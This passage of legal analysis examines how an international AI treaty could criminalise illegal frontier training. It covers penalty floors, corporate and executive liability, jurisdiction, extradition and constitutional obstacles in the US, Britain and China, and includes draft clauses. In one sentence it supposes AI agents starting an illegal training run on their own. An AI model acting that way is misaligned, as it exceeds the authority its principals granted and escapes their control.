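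It is too early to judge the effect of either 2024 directive on prosecutions. The new offences can't apply to earlier conduct, and smuggling cases often take years to investigate. The Commission must report by May 2027 on whether states have passed the laws the sanctions directive requires, but its evaluation of whether those laws work isn't due until May 2030. The Stuttgart case shows that a determined prosecutor could obtain a heavy sentence before the directive changed German law.

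### Whether higher maximums distort national sentencing

Criminal codes rank crimes by seriousness, and a minimum maximum penalty can upset the ranking. Suppose a country's longest sentence for an assault that causes serious injury is four years. The sanctions directive requires it to allow five years for selling €100,000 of banned machinery. Parliament then has to either accept that its code treats the sale as worse than the assault, or raise the sentence for assault and probably for several other crimes. Countries with mild sentences, such as the Nordic ones, have to make the largest changes. A group of European criminal law professors raised this problem in a 2009 manifesto and argued that EU legislators should respect the internal coherence of national systems.

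The usual reply is that the directives change how severely a judge may punish the worst cases and do not dictate sentences in ordinary ones. The sanctions directive sets no minimum sentence or fine, and says courts should take account of the circumstances of each case. A judge in the country above can still give the machinery seller six months and the violent attacker three years. Governments also accepted these figures when they negotiated the text, and any that found them intolerable could have used the emergency brake.

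This answers the worry about actual sentences fairly well, but a maximum sentence has other effects. In many countries it determines whether police can tap a suspect's phone or hold the suspect before trial. The sanctions directive normally requires a limitation period (the time within which the state must act) of at least five years for any offence with a maximum sentence of five years or more. Raising the maximum from four years to five can therefore expose every suspect to a longer and more intrusive investigation, including those who would never have received more than a fine.

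For AI, these effects are partly intended, because investigators will need strong powers to find a hidden training run. The distortion would also affect very few people if the crime covered only deliberate breaches by frontier developers. It would become a serious objection if the same penalty figures applied to researchers who misjudged what work was permitted.

### What an AI treaty could copy

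Governments can agree on penalty figures without giving up their vetoes, as EU states did in the 2005 framework decision on pollution from ships, which needed unanimous support. The Commission could not then sue a state for ignoring such a decision. The EU's Court of Justice later annulled the 2005 decision because the Council had used the wrong procedure, an objection that would not apply to an ordinary treaty.

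But those governments already shared a single market and a good deal of criminal law, unlike the United States and China. This difference matters less because both countries already allow long sentences for serious crimes, so a floor of five or eight years would require little change from them. Lenient states would have to change the most, and they are also where developers trying to avoid the treaty would be most likely to go.

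A treaty could add these figures to the strong version of the penalty clause, which lists illegal training in paragraph (a), concealment in paragraph (b) and defying an order to stop in paragraph (c):

> Each Party shall ensure that the offence in paragraph (a) is punishable by a maximum term of imprisonment of at least eight years, and the offences in paragraphs (b) and (c) by a maximum of at least five years. Each Party shall ensure that an organisation responsible for any of these offences is punishable by a criminal or administrative fine. The maximum fine shall be at least €40 million, 5 percent of the organisation's worldwide annual turnover or five times its spending on the illegal project, whichever is highest.

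Allowing administrative fines for organisations follows the two EU directives and also accommodates countries whose law does not recognise crimes by companies. The words "whichever is highest" remove the choice that weakens the EU's fines, and the figure based on spending covers start-ups with no sales.

This wording would settle arguments that words like "dissuasive" leave open. A country with maximum penalties of four years in prison and a £2 million fine would be in breach. In ControlAI's draft bill for Britain, the two-year maximum sentences for hiding information and defying a suspension notice would have to rise to five years, and the alternative fine of £18 million would also have to rise. The 20-year maximum in the American bill would satisfy the prison rule for any of the listed offences it covers.

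An AI treaty could not rely on the EU's system for interpreting and enforcing the figures. If France interprets "serious negligence" in a very unusual way, a French court can ask the Court of Justice for a ruling, and the Commission can sue France if its interpretation is wrong. Under a treaty, each state's courts would have the last word in practice, so the text would have to define such terms itself. It would also need a way to update the amounts in euros, because inflation of 3 percent a year would cut the real value of €40 million by about a quarter in ten years.

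EU member states can also outvote a reluctant government, whereas a government that objects to a treaty can refuse to join it. If an eight-year floor for illegal training would keep out a country with large data centres, negotiators should accept five years, which would still exceed the four-year threshold in the UN conventions on organised crime and cybercrime.

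## Reaching companies, officials and conduct abroad

A maximum sentence of five or eight years deters only people whom a court can try. The developer of a forbidden model may be a company in a country that does not convict companies, a government ministry, or a team whose managers, engineers and chips are in different countries.

### Countries that do not convict companies

German law has no criminal liability for companies, traditionally because guilt is held to require a moral choice, which only a human being can make. Britain, the United States and China all convict companies. If an AI treaty required states to convict companies, Germany would have to abandon a basic principle of its criminal law or stay out of the treaty.

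The OECD bribery convention avoids this problem with a compromise. Article 2 requires every party to make companies liable for bribing foreign officials, but "in accordance with its legal principles". Under Article 3, a country whose law does not recognise crimes by companies must impose effective, proportionate and dissuasive non-criminal penalties, including financial ones. The OECD's *Commentaries on the Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials* (1997) confirm that such a country need not make companies criminally liable. The negotiators wanted "functional equivalence" between national measures rather than uniformity.

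Article 10 of the UN organised crime convention also says that a company's liability "may be criminal, civil or administrative", and that it does not replace the criminal liability of the people who committed the offence. The Council of Europe comparison of the treaties shows that the new UN cybercrime convention uses almost the same wording.

Non-criminal penalties can be heavy. In 2018 German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion over its diesel emissions fraud without a criminal conviction. But only €5 million was punishment, and the other €995 million removed the company's economic gain. A developer that has trained an illegal model but sold nothing may have no gain to remove. That would leave only the punitive part, which Germany generally caps at €10 million, even for an intentional crime. Linking the maximum fine to spending on the project would allow a heavy fine on such a developer.

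The OECD commentaries also mention penalties other than fines, such as excluding a company from public contracts, banning it from certain commercial activities, placing it under court supervision and winding it up. For an AI developer, a ten-year ban on training models or holding large numbers of chips might hurt more than a fine and would do more for public safety.

The compromise can make it harder to get evidence from abroad. Countries usually help each other with evidence in criminal cases, so a foreign government might refuse to send training logs to a German regulator pursuing a company for an administrative offence. Article 9 of the bribery convention addresses this by requiring legal assistance in non-criminal proceedings against companies too. An AI treaty that copied Articles 2 and 3 without Article 9 would let the regulator fine the company but give it no assurance of getting evidence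 held abroad.

### Whose conduct counts as the company's

A company acts only through people, so the law needs a rule for whose crimes count as the company's. American federal courts hold a company responsible for crimes that any employee commits in the course of the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. English courts traditionally required guilt in someone senior enough to be the company's "directing mind", which made large companies hard to convict. Parliament has since widened the rule to cover senior managers. The OECD and UN conventions let each country choose its own rule.

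The Budapest cybercrime convention is more specific. Under Article 12, a company is liable if someone in a leading position commits the offence for its benefit. It is also liable if poor supervision by such a person made it possible for a subordinate to do so.

The supervision rule would suit AI companies well, except that it applies only when the subordinate is "a natural person". It would not cover an illegal run that AI agents started on their own, however careless the managers had been. A treaty could close this gap by adding "or an AI system operating under its authority".

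A corporate group could also limit its fine by using a subsidiary. ControlAI's draft bill for Britain bases the maximum fine on the turnover of the "person" convicted. If a group with sales of £10 billion put its illegal project in a subsidiary with no sales, the maximum would fall from £1 billion to £18 million unless prosecutors also convicted the parent. European competition law avoids this by treating a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking and using the whole group's turnover. An AI treaty should do the same.

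### Executives

Under section 22 of ControlAI's draft, an individual who is "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence is also guilty of it. The draft defines companies as persons, so a chief executive can face life imprisonment if the company commits the main offence.

The draft does not define "responsible". British statutes more often make directors guilty if a company's offence happened with their "consent or connivance", which normally requires them to have known about it. Suppose a board of eight approves a £2 billion budget, and three directors know that the "infrastructure" line pays for a forbidden project. Under the usual formula, a court could convict those three. Under section 22, all eight are arguably partly responsible, and the other five would have to rely on the draft's demanding three-part defence.

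Courts have sometimes accepted liability this broad, but usually where the punishment was small. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning. His fine was $250. Convicting an executive on the same basis for an offence with a possible life sentence would be much harder to justify.

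For sentencing, ControlAI's draft counts "shadow directors" as senior decision-makers, meaning people with no formal post whose instructions the directors usually follow. A founder who has left the board but still controls it might be one. The definition would be more useful in the section on guilt, where it would stop a founder from avoiding responsibility by resigning.

The strong version of the treaty clause covers people who direct or order an illegal run, but it does not clearly cover an executive who learns of one and lets it continue. Adding "or knowingly permitting, with the power to stop it" to paragraph (d) would cover that executive but not directors who knew nothing. Regulators could fine directors who should have asked more questions.

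### Governments that run the forbidden project

MIRI's draft bans governments as well as companies from training models above the limit. Governments are the developers best able to hide a large project, and criminal law works worst against them because the police and prosecutors who would have to investigate work for the same government.

Leaders may also be immune from prosecution in their own countries. The US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that a former president cannot be prosecuted for exercising core constitutional powers and is presumptively immune for other official acts. A president who ordered the army to train a forbidden model would probably benefit from that ruling, and could pardon everyone else involved for any federal crime.

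British Acts of Parliament do not normally bind the Crown, here meaning the government, unless they make clear that they do. Sections 11 and 16 of ControlAI's draft bind the Crown to Parts 2 and 3, which contain the bans, but not to Part 4, which contains the penalties, inspections and suspension notices. A defence ministry that built superintelligence would therefore be breaking the law, but it is doubtful whether a court could fine it or an inspector could demand entry to its data centre. Even if a court could impose a fine, it would only move public money from one government account to another.

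Ministers and civil servants could still face prosecution as individuals, since the draft does not exempt them. But the Home Secretary controls inspections and would have to order one against cabinet colleagues. Parliament could improve the draft by extending inspection powers to government sites and allowing the High Court to declare a government project unlawful. Several British statutes already provide for such declarations instead of prosecuting the Crown.

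In a foreign court, the main obstacle would be officials' immunity. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers are immune from prosecution in other countries while in office. In 2002 the International Court of Justice, the UN court that decides disputes between states, ordered Belgium to cancel an arrest warrant for the Congolese foreign minister. Other officials are generally immune for acts performed on behalf of their state, even after leaving office. Courts have recognised exceptions for a few crimes, such as torture, but never for training an AI model, and a training run ordered for the armed forces looks very much like an official act.

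The parties could waive this immunity in the treaty. The UN corruption convention has a milder rule that each country should find an "appropriate balance" between its own officials' immunities and the ability to prosecute them. The United States and China are unlikely to let each other's judges try their generals, so even if the treaty included a waiver, they probably wouldn't use it against each other.

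Other governments would have to do most of the enforcement. Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which the other must give within five days. The Executive Council can then order extra monitoring, require the state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also call an inspection of a suspected site, and the host state must give access within 24 hours.

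All of these Council decisions require consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own secret project. The other would then have to rely on Article XII, which allows a state with credible evidence to act alone. That state would normally start with trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans, and could use cyberattacks or strikes on data centres as a last resort. The Council reviews such action only afterwards. This is a dangerous way to enforce a treaty between nuclear powers, and states would be less likely to need it if a suspected state could not veto inspections of its own territory.

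People inside the secret project can still be sources of information. The draft obliges parties to offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families. This protection may matter more to an engineer whose own government is violating the treaty than any immunity that government's courts could promise.

### A company, an engineer and chips in three countries

Scher and colleagues describe a case that involves three countries. Suppose the company is in London, the engineer is a Brazilian citizen working from São Paulo, and the chips are in Malaysia. All three countries have joined the treaty, and the company and the engineer train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations.

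Article VIII of the draft covers this case well for prohibited research. It forbids states from assisting the work, including by funding, hosting or supervising it, so each of the three states is responsible for its part. Article IV, on training runs, has no such list. It forbids each state to permit runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction", and each could argue that the run took place in one of the others.

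A country's criminal law normally covers what happens on its territory. Malaysia has the most obvious claim to jurisdiction, because the computation took place there, and its police can seize the chips and stop the run. But the engineer and the directors are elsewhere, and the Malaysian data centre's owner may have known nothing. Article 4 of the OECD bribery convention offers a better rule, requiring a country to claim jurisdiction when someone commits the offence "in whole or in part" on its territory. The commentaries add that the offence need not have an extensive physical connection to the country. Under that rule, Brazil can also prosecute, because the engineer typed her commands there, and so can Britain, where the directors planned and paid for the run.

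ControlAI's draft is less clear about the London directors. It covers activities only if a "substantial part" of the technical, computational, operational or organisational steps takes place in the United Kingdom. Planning the whole project from London probably qualifies, but a single board vote might not. The draft also has a rule for people who direct or influence an illegal project, but it applies only to projects carried out in Britain, so it would help to convict a foreign investor who controls a laboratory in Manchester but not a London director who controls chips in Malaysia. The drafters could fix this by making it an offence to direct a forbidden project from Britain, wherever the chips are.

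Nationality gives countries another ground for prosecution. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to apply its criminal law to its own citizens anywhere in the world. If an AI treaty had the same rule, Brazil could prosecute the engineer even if she had moved to Malaysia for the project, and Britain could prosecute British directors who managed it from Dubai. ControlAI's draft has no nationality rule, so those directors might commit no British offence if they left London first.

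Other treaties require less. The OECD convention imposes nationality jurisdiction only on countries that already prosecute their citizens for crimes abroad, and the UN cybercrime convention makes it optional. The chemical weapons rule covers only individuals. An AI treaty should extend the rule to companies, whose nationality is usually that of the country where they are registered.

Finally, a country can prosecute a suspect because the suspect is in its territory. If the engineer went to Kenya on holiday, and Kenya had joined the treaty and passed a law allowing this, a Kenyan court could try her even though the offence had no connection with Kenya.

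| Ground for prosecution | Who could prosecute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Territory, read narrowly | Malaysia | The suspects are elsewhere |
| Territory, read broadly | Malaysia, Brazil and Britain | Suspects may leave all three |
| Nationality | Brazil for the engineer, Britain for British directors | Misses the company unless the treaty includes it |
| Presence | Any member state that a suspect enters | Evidence and witnesses are far away |

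If several countries can prosecute, they need to agree on which one will. Both the OECD and UN conventions require them to consult each other but do not rank their claims. In this case, Malaysia should stop the run and secure the logs, and Britain should try the directors. Without an agreement, the engineer could face trial more than once, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids a second trial for the same offence only within the same country.

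### Dual criminality

Jurisdiction is of little use if the suspect is in a country that will not extradite them. Most countries extradite only for conduct that is a crime under both their own law and the requesting country's, a condition called dual criminality.

A country may be unable to extradite someone for conduct that its own law does not make a crime. American prosecutors wanted to try Ian Norris, the British former head of the engineering firm Morgan Crucible, for fixing prices. In 2008 the House of Lords ruled that Britain could not extradite him on that charge, because price-fixing by itself had not been a crime in Britain at the time of the alleged conduct. Parliament had since made it one, but too late for his case. Britain did extradite him in 2010 for obstructing the American investigation, which was a crime in both countries, and he received 18 months in prison. His case is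 a strong argument for an AI treaty to make concealment a crime everywhere, as paragraph (b) of the strong clause does.

Under the UN cybercrime convention, an offence need not have the same name in both countries, as long as the underlying conduct is a crime in each. But two countries with severe AI laws could still be unable to extradite to each other if those laws ban different conduct. Suppose Malaysia makes it a crime to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations and asks Britain to extradite the London directors. If Britain had enacted ControlAI's draft, which has no such limit and bans only work towards superintelligence, the directors could argue that they were building a large but harmless model. If a British judge agreed, they would not be extradited.

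The OECD convention deals with such mismatches by treating dual criminality as met whenever the conduct falls within the convention's definition of bribery. An AI treaty should include the same rule, but it will help only if national extradition laws give effect to it, since a British judge, for example, must apply the British statute whatever the treaty provides.

A low maximum sentence can block extradition just as a missing offence does. The Budapest convention covers extradition only if both countries set a maximum sentence of at least one year in prison for the offence, and the organised crime and cybercrime conventions reserve some of their help for crimes with a maximum of at least four years. If Brazil punished illegal training with at most six months in prison, or with fines alone, Malaysia could usually not obtain a foreign suspect hiding there. Britain would have a similar problem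 requesting extradition for breaches of the rules on safety precautions in ControlAI's draft, which carry only a fine. Article 3 of the bribery convention requires prison terms "sufficient to enable effective mutual legal assistance and extradition". An AI treaty that required a maximum sentence of at least five years would achieve this without anyone having to judge what is sufficient.

Developers seeking to avoid prosecution might prefer a lax member of the treaty to a country outside it. MIRI's draft sets a presumption against exporting AI chips to non-members, but generally lets members buy them. A team in a member state with no criminal offence could therefore work near a legal supply of chips, safe from extradition. Monitoring of data centres would make it hard to hide a large training run there, but would do much less to stop a small group doing prohibited research, since the group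 could move at short notice.

### Extradite or prosecute

Many countries refuse to extradite their own citizens. Brazil's constitution forbids it for anyone born Brazilian, so neither Malaysia nor Britain could put the engineer on trial if she stayed in Brazil. Treaties often require a country that refuses extradition to submit the case to its own prosecutors. The prosecutors do not have to bring charges if the evidence is weak, but they must treat the case as seriously as a comparable domestic one.

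The scope of this duty varies. In the OECD, organised crime and cybercrime conventions, it applies when a country refuses extradition solely because the suspect is its citizen. That covers the engineer in Brazil, but not a foreign suspect whom a court protects for another reason. In 2022, for example, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Poland could not extradite a Taiwanese fraud suspect to China because of the risk of ill-treatment there. Under this narrower duty, Poland would not have had to prosecute him.

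The UN Convention against Torture has the wider version. A country that has a suspect on its territory and does not extradite them must submit the case to its prosecutors, whatever the suspect's nationality. The International Court of Justice's *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012), a summary of its judgment in *Belgium v. Senegal*, explains what this requires in practice. *Questions Relating to the Obligation to Extradite or Prosecute* (Andenas and Weatherall, 2013) describes the case as the court's first pronouncement on the subject.

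Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, a period of alleged mass torture and killing, and then fled to Senegal. Victims filed a complaint there in 2000. Senegal had been bound by the torture convention since 1987 but had never passed a law allowing its courts to try torture committed abroad by foreigners, so the courts dismissed the case. In 2005 Belgium asked for his extradition, but a court in Dakar ruled that a former president had immunity for his official acts. Senegal passed the necessary law in 2007 but argued that it could not afford the trial without foreign money.

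Belgium sued, and in July 2012 the International Court of Justice unanimously ordered Senegal to submit the case to its prosecutors without further delay if it did not extradite him. The judges explained that the convention obliges a state to prosecute, but that the state can relieve itself of this obligation by choosing to extradite. Neither the gaps in Senegal's law nor the cost of a trial excused the delay. A state has to pass the required criminal law as soon as the treaty binds it.

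The court held that every party to the torture convention has a legal interest in seeing suspects face justice, so Belgium did not have to show that Habré had harmed any Belgians. This may be the part of the judgment that matters most for an AI treaty. If the same reasoning applied, any member could take action against a country that sheltered illegal developers, even if the developers had not yet hurt anyone.

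But the court could hear this case only because the torture convention lets parties bring disputes to it. MIRI's draft sends disputes to the Executive Council instead. The United States and China both opted out of the torture convention's article on disputes, so they would probably resist a similar article in an AI treaty.

Legislating late would also do more damage in an AI case. Senegal changed its constitution in 2008 to allow trials for acts that were already crimes under international law when they took place. Training an AI model is not a crime under international law. If a country passed its AI offence two years late, its courts could probably never punish what developers did there in the meantime.

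A special court in Senegal convicted Habré in 2016 and sentenced him to life in prison, more than 25 years after he lost power. A duty to extradite or prosecute therefore works too slowly to stop a training run. It is useful because people deciding whether to join an illegal project would know that any member state they later lived in would have to prosecute or extradite them.

### The United States and China

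The United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries, but not with China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. This gap matters more for AI than for most crimes because frontier developers are mostly in those two countries.

The Congressional Research Service's *An Abridged Sketch of Extradition To and From the United States* (2016) calls extradition under American law "a creature of treaty". An AI treaty could itself supply the legal basis. The UN conventions allow states to use them this way but do not require it, and the United States declared when it ratified the organised crime convention that it would not do so. China's extradition law forbids handing over Chinese citizens. Even a well-drafted extradition article would therefore probably produce few extraditions between the two countries.

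Informal alternatives to extradition are unreliable. The Congressional Research Service notes that governments sometimes use immigration law instead. In 2004 the United States returned Yu Zhendong, a fugitive Chinese bank manager, after China promised not to execute him. This works only for foreigners, and only while relations are good enough for each side to trust the other's promises.

The two countries can also ask a third to arrest someone who is travelling, which can harm the third. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at America's request, on a charge of misleading a bank about business in Iran. China detained two Canadians days later. A Canadian judge ruled that dual criminality was satisfied because fraud was a crime in both Canada and America, but Meng went home in September 2021 after a deal with American prosecutors,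 and China released the Canadians. A government asked to arrest the head of a Chinese or American AI laboratory would take this case into account.

In practice, then, each country would have to prosecute its own citizens for crimes committed abroad. Suppose a Chinese engineer helps to run an illegal project in California and flies home before the police arrive. China would have to treat the work in California as a crime under Chinese law, accept American evidence and put the engineer on trial. The two governments have had an agreement on sharing evidence in criminal cases since 2001, so the project's logs, at least, could reach a Chinese court. The United States would have to do the same for an American who broke the rules in Shanghai and returned to Seattle.

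A jurisdiction clause for an AI treaty could read:

> Each Party shall establish jurisdiction over an offence under this Agreement when any part of the offence takes place in its territory, when the offender is its national or an organisation registered under its law, or when the suspect is present in its territory. A Party that finds a suspect in its territory and does not extradite that person, for whatever reason, shall submit the case to its own prosecutors without undue delay.

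The second paragraph would matter most between the United States and China. Neither would have to extradite its citizens to the other, but each would have a duty to the other to investigate seriously. Both already accept almost the same duty for people who steal nuclear material, under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, but they have much less experience of applying it to executives of their own leading companies.

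## Passing the law under different constitutions

The United States and China can each prosecute their own engineers for breaking an AI treaty only if they have first made the conduct a crime under domestic law. After signing, a government usually has to win approval for the treaty, ratify it, get the legislature to pass a statute and bring the statute into force. Constitutions differ in the order of these steps and in who carries them out, and any step can fail.

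Britain normally passes the statute before it ratifies the treaty. The Landmines Act became law on 28 July 1998 and Britain ratified the Mine Ban Convention three days later, so it was never a party to the convention without having the required crime in its law. The United States has sometimes ratified first and passed the statute later.

### Two votes in Washington

In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present but doesn't need approval from the House of Representatives. A criminal statute has to pass both chambers. The country can therefore become bound by treaty to punish an act that the House then declines to make a crime.

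The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* traces how long the United States took to approve and implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. The country signed it in January 1993. A Senate committee held hearings in two successive Congresses and recommended approval with seven conditions and 11 declarations, but the treaty apparently lacked the votes and did not reach the floor then. The Senate consented in April 1997, just before the convention took effect, and attached many pages of conditions. Congress passed the required penal legislation in October 1998, near the end of a spending bill of more than 900 pages. By then, the United States had belonged to the convention for almost 18 months.

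None of the Senate's conditions concerned the criminal penalties. Senators worried about international inspectors in American factories and doubted that the treaty would disarm anyone. Inspections of data centres would probably raise similar objections to an AI treaty, and the companies objecting would be richer.

Congress could avoid the gap by approving the agreement in an ordinary bill, as it did in 1972 for an interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic missiles. The same bill could create the offence, so the country could not join without also making breaches a crime. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, fewer than the 67 a treaty may need. Some senators would resent losing their special role in approving treaties.

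### What Congress may punish

The US federal government has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and these do not include a general power over crime. The states prosecute most assaults, thefts and murders. A federal AI offence must therefore rest on a listed power, and a treaty may supply one.

In the United States, a treaty can allow Congress to pass laws that it could not otherwise pass. The leading case is *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Lower courts had struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds because hunting was a matter for the states. The United States then made a treaty with Great Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing that law, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes reasoned that Congress may pass whatever law is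 necessary and proper to carry out a valid treaty.

Ninety-four years later, the court had a chance to decide how far this goes. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her closest friend pregnant. She stole an arsenic-based compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical on Amazon, and went to the friend's home at least 24 times to spread them on her car door, mailbox and door knob. The friend's only injury was a minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water. Local police did nothing, but postal inspectors installed cameras and caught Bond.

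Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. The statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, and exempts only peaceful uses and a few others. Bond pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal and was sentenced to six years in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction but remarked that the law turned "each kitchen cupboard and cleaning cabinet in America" into a possible weapons cache.

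In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to overturn Bond's conviction, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, held that the statute did not cover her conduct, so he did not decide the constitutional question. He reasoned that courts should not read a federal law as taking over purely local crime unless Congress has clearly indicated that it should, and that nobody would naturally call what Bond did chemical warfare.

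Justice Antonin Scalia thought the statute plainly covered her and was unconstitutional as applied. He thought the power to make treaties lets Congress do things like pay negotiators, but not carry out the treaty afterwards. Otherwise, he argued, Congress would always be "only one treaty away" from a general power over crime. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed, and added that treaties may deal only with relations between nations, not purely domestic affairs. Justice Samuel Alito accepted Scalia's reading of the statute, but his constitutional reason was that treaties must address matters of legitimate international concern.

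An AI treaty would easily pass Alito's test, since a dangerous model trained in Texas could harm people in Shanghai. Scalia's argument would be a bigger threat, because if courts accepted it, Congress could not rely on the treaty to create any implementing crime. Congress could protect the law by also relying on its power over interstate commerce, since large training runs use chips bought across state lines to build products that companies sell nationwide. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to ban even marijuana that people grew at home for their own use. Prosecutors in Bond's case had given up the commerce argument, so the court did not consider it.

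The majority's approach matters more for the wording of the offence. The American bill forbids anyone to possess a system with even one "precursor characteristic", so a student with a chatbot on a laptop could be committing a crime. A judge might use *Bond* to exclude the student. But the student could not count on that, because the decision protects the states' traditional control of local crime, and no state has a traditional crime of possessing AI. Scalia's objection to the majority's approach would also apply, because nobody can tell in advance what is a felony if judges narrow a broad definition case by case.

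A limit of 10²⁴ operations avoids both problems, because it covers no ordinary household activity and leaves judges little reason to narrow the offence. Congress should also state that the offence applies to runs inside a single state. Roberts pointed out that the chemical weapons treaty lets each country implement it "in accordance with its constitutional processes" and allows enforcement by either state or federal prosecutors. But leaving enforcement of an AI treaty to the fifty states would encourage developers to operate in the laxest one.

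### Free speech and forbidden research

*Missouri v. Holland* does not let a treaty override an express prohibition in the Constitution, such as the First Amendment's ban on laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Scalia wrote in *Bond* that the court would not give such a law "the time of day". Making an AI treaty's duty to punish stricter therefore can't solve a free-speech problem.

Limits on training would probably survive a First Amendment challenge. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) argue that a model's weights are almost never anyone's expression, because no human writes them or can read them. They compare safety rules to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it stops protesters from burning effigies. They were defending a California bill that regulated models, but their argument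 is stronger for a limit on the number of operations used in training, which applies regardless of what the model says.

TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) takes the opposite view of model output. It relies on readers' right to encounter ideas, whether or not a human wrote them. A court could accept this whole argument and still uphold a limit on training, much as it could uphold a limit on a printing works' electricity use.

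Research is different, because scientists write papers for other people to read. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider what would happen if Congress let officials classify AI research as secret. Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, so it is notable that this paper finds serious legal obstacles to one of the agreement's main tools. (MIRI's page for it, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls it a starting point outside the team's expertise.)

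Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. They draw on a 1990s case in which the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to publish his encryption program. Two courts sided with him, but the second agreed to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision never became binding. Engineers discuss algorithms much as cryptographers discussed his program, but a model can have a trillion weights, and nobody discusses them individually.

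Stopping publication in advance is called a prior restraint, and American courts presume it is unconstitutional. According to Mark and Scher, the government would have to show that the research posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The nearest precedent is a dispute over the hydrogen bomb.

In 1979 the journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive* explaining how the hydrogen bomb worked, using sources he said were unclassified. The government asked a court to stop publication under the Atomic Energy Act. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily banned publication of the technical parts. Judge Robert Warren did not think anyone could build the bomb in a basement, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build one sooner. He considered wrongly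 allowing publication, which "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", a worse mistake than wrongly silencing the magazine, though that would damage a cherished right.

That reasoning would appeal to anyone who fears superintelligence, because a published improvement in training also saves rivals from trying methods that don't work, and the possible harm is also irreversible. But Warren's case concerned a weapon that had existed for 26 years, and he had a statute that defined the secret and sworn statements from the secretaries of state and defence. An AI prosecutor would have experts who disagree about whether the danger exists at all. If the treaty's controls on chips were working, the defence could also argue that nobody could use the new method to do harm any time soon, so a more effective treaty would make it harder to show that the threat was immediate.

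No higher court reviewed Warren's decision on its merits. Government physicists sent a senator a letter listing public sources for the same secret. Officials classified the letter, but seven newspapers printed it. After another newspaper printed a second letter, the government gave up the case, an appeals court lifted the ban, and the magazine published its article in November, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

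Prosecutors could instead have punished people after publication. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported that the Justice Department was considering criminal charges over the disclosures. None followed. Mark and Scher explain that such cases are rare because a trial may reveal more secrets than the leak did. To convict a scientist of publishing a forbidden AI training method, prosecutors might likewise have to explain in open court why it works so well.

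These problems are less serious for the strong version of the penalty clause than for a general research ban, because the clause makes research a crime only after an order to stop. If the order covers experiments on chips, it restricts conduct rather than speech. If it forbids someone to publish, it is a prior restraint, and the regulator would have to get a judge's approval quickly. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and prove their case there. An American AI statute should copy that procedure for any order that affects publication.

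### Ministers' orders in Britain

British ministers can ratify a treaty if they lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days and neither House objects, but ratification alone cannot make it a crime to breach an AI treaty.

The United Nations Act 1946 lets ministers make orders to carry out certain Security Council decisions without a prior vote in Parliament. If the Council ever issued an AI version of Resolution 1540, ministers might be tempted to create the offence by such an order, since that would be the quickest way.

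The government used the Act this way after the attacks of 11 September 2001. One order let the Treasury freeze the money of suspected terrorists, and another did the same for people on a UN list. Both made it a crime to deal with those people's assets. In January 2010, in *Ahmed v. HM Treasury*, the UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed the order on suspected terrorists. The Security Council had told states to freeze the assets of people who commit terrorist acts or try to. The Treasury had extended this to anyone it reasonably suspected, and the 1946 Act did not authorise so severe a step when the Council had not required it.

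The court also quashed a central part of the second order, by six votes to one according to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2010). That order did follow the Council's list, but it left the people on it with no effective way to challenge their listing in court. General words in an Act were not enough to remove such a basic right.

The Treasury asked the UK Supreme Court to delay the effect of its ruling so that banks would keep the accounts frozen. The court refused, because a delay would work only by misleading the banks about the law. Lord Phillips wrote that the court should not lend itself to a procedure "designed to obfuscate the effect of its judgment". Parliament passed an emergency Act on 10 February, two weeks after the judgment.

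Two weeks would be a serious gap in an AI case, because a company that learned its training limit was void could perform a great many operations before Parliament acted, and Parliament could not fairly punish it for them afterwards. If ministers are to set limits or issue stop orders, the AI statute should grant those powers in specific words and let the people affected appeal.

### China: one body, two decisions

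The process can stall at fewer points in China. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which usually meets every two months, decides whether to ratify important treaties. It can also amend the Criminal Law, and has done so about a dozen times since the 1997 revision. It could approve an AI treaty and create the offence in a single session.

China has to make a treaty crime an offence in its own law before its courts can punish it. Article 9 of the Criminal Law extends the code to crimes in treaties that China has joined, within the scope of its obligations. This gives courts jurisdiction over an offender, but another article has to supply the offence, because Article 3 allows punishment only for acts that the law expressly defines as crimes, and treaties do not set Chinese sentences.

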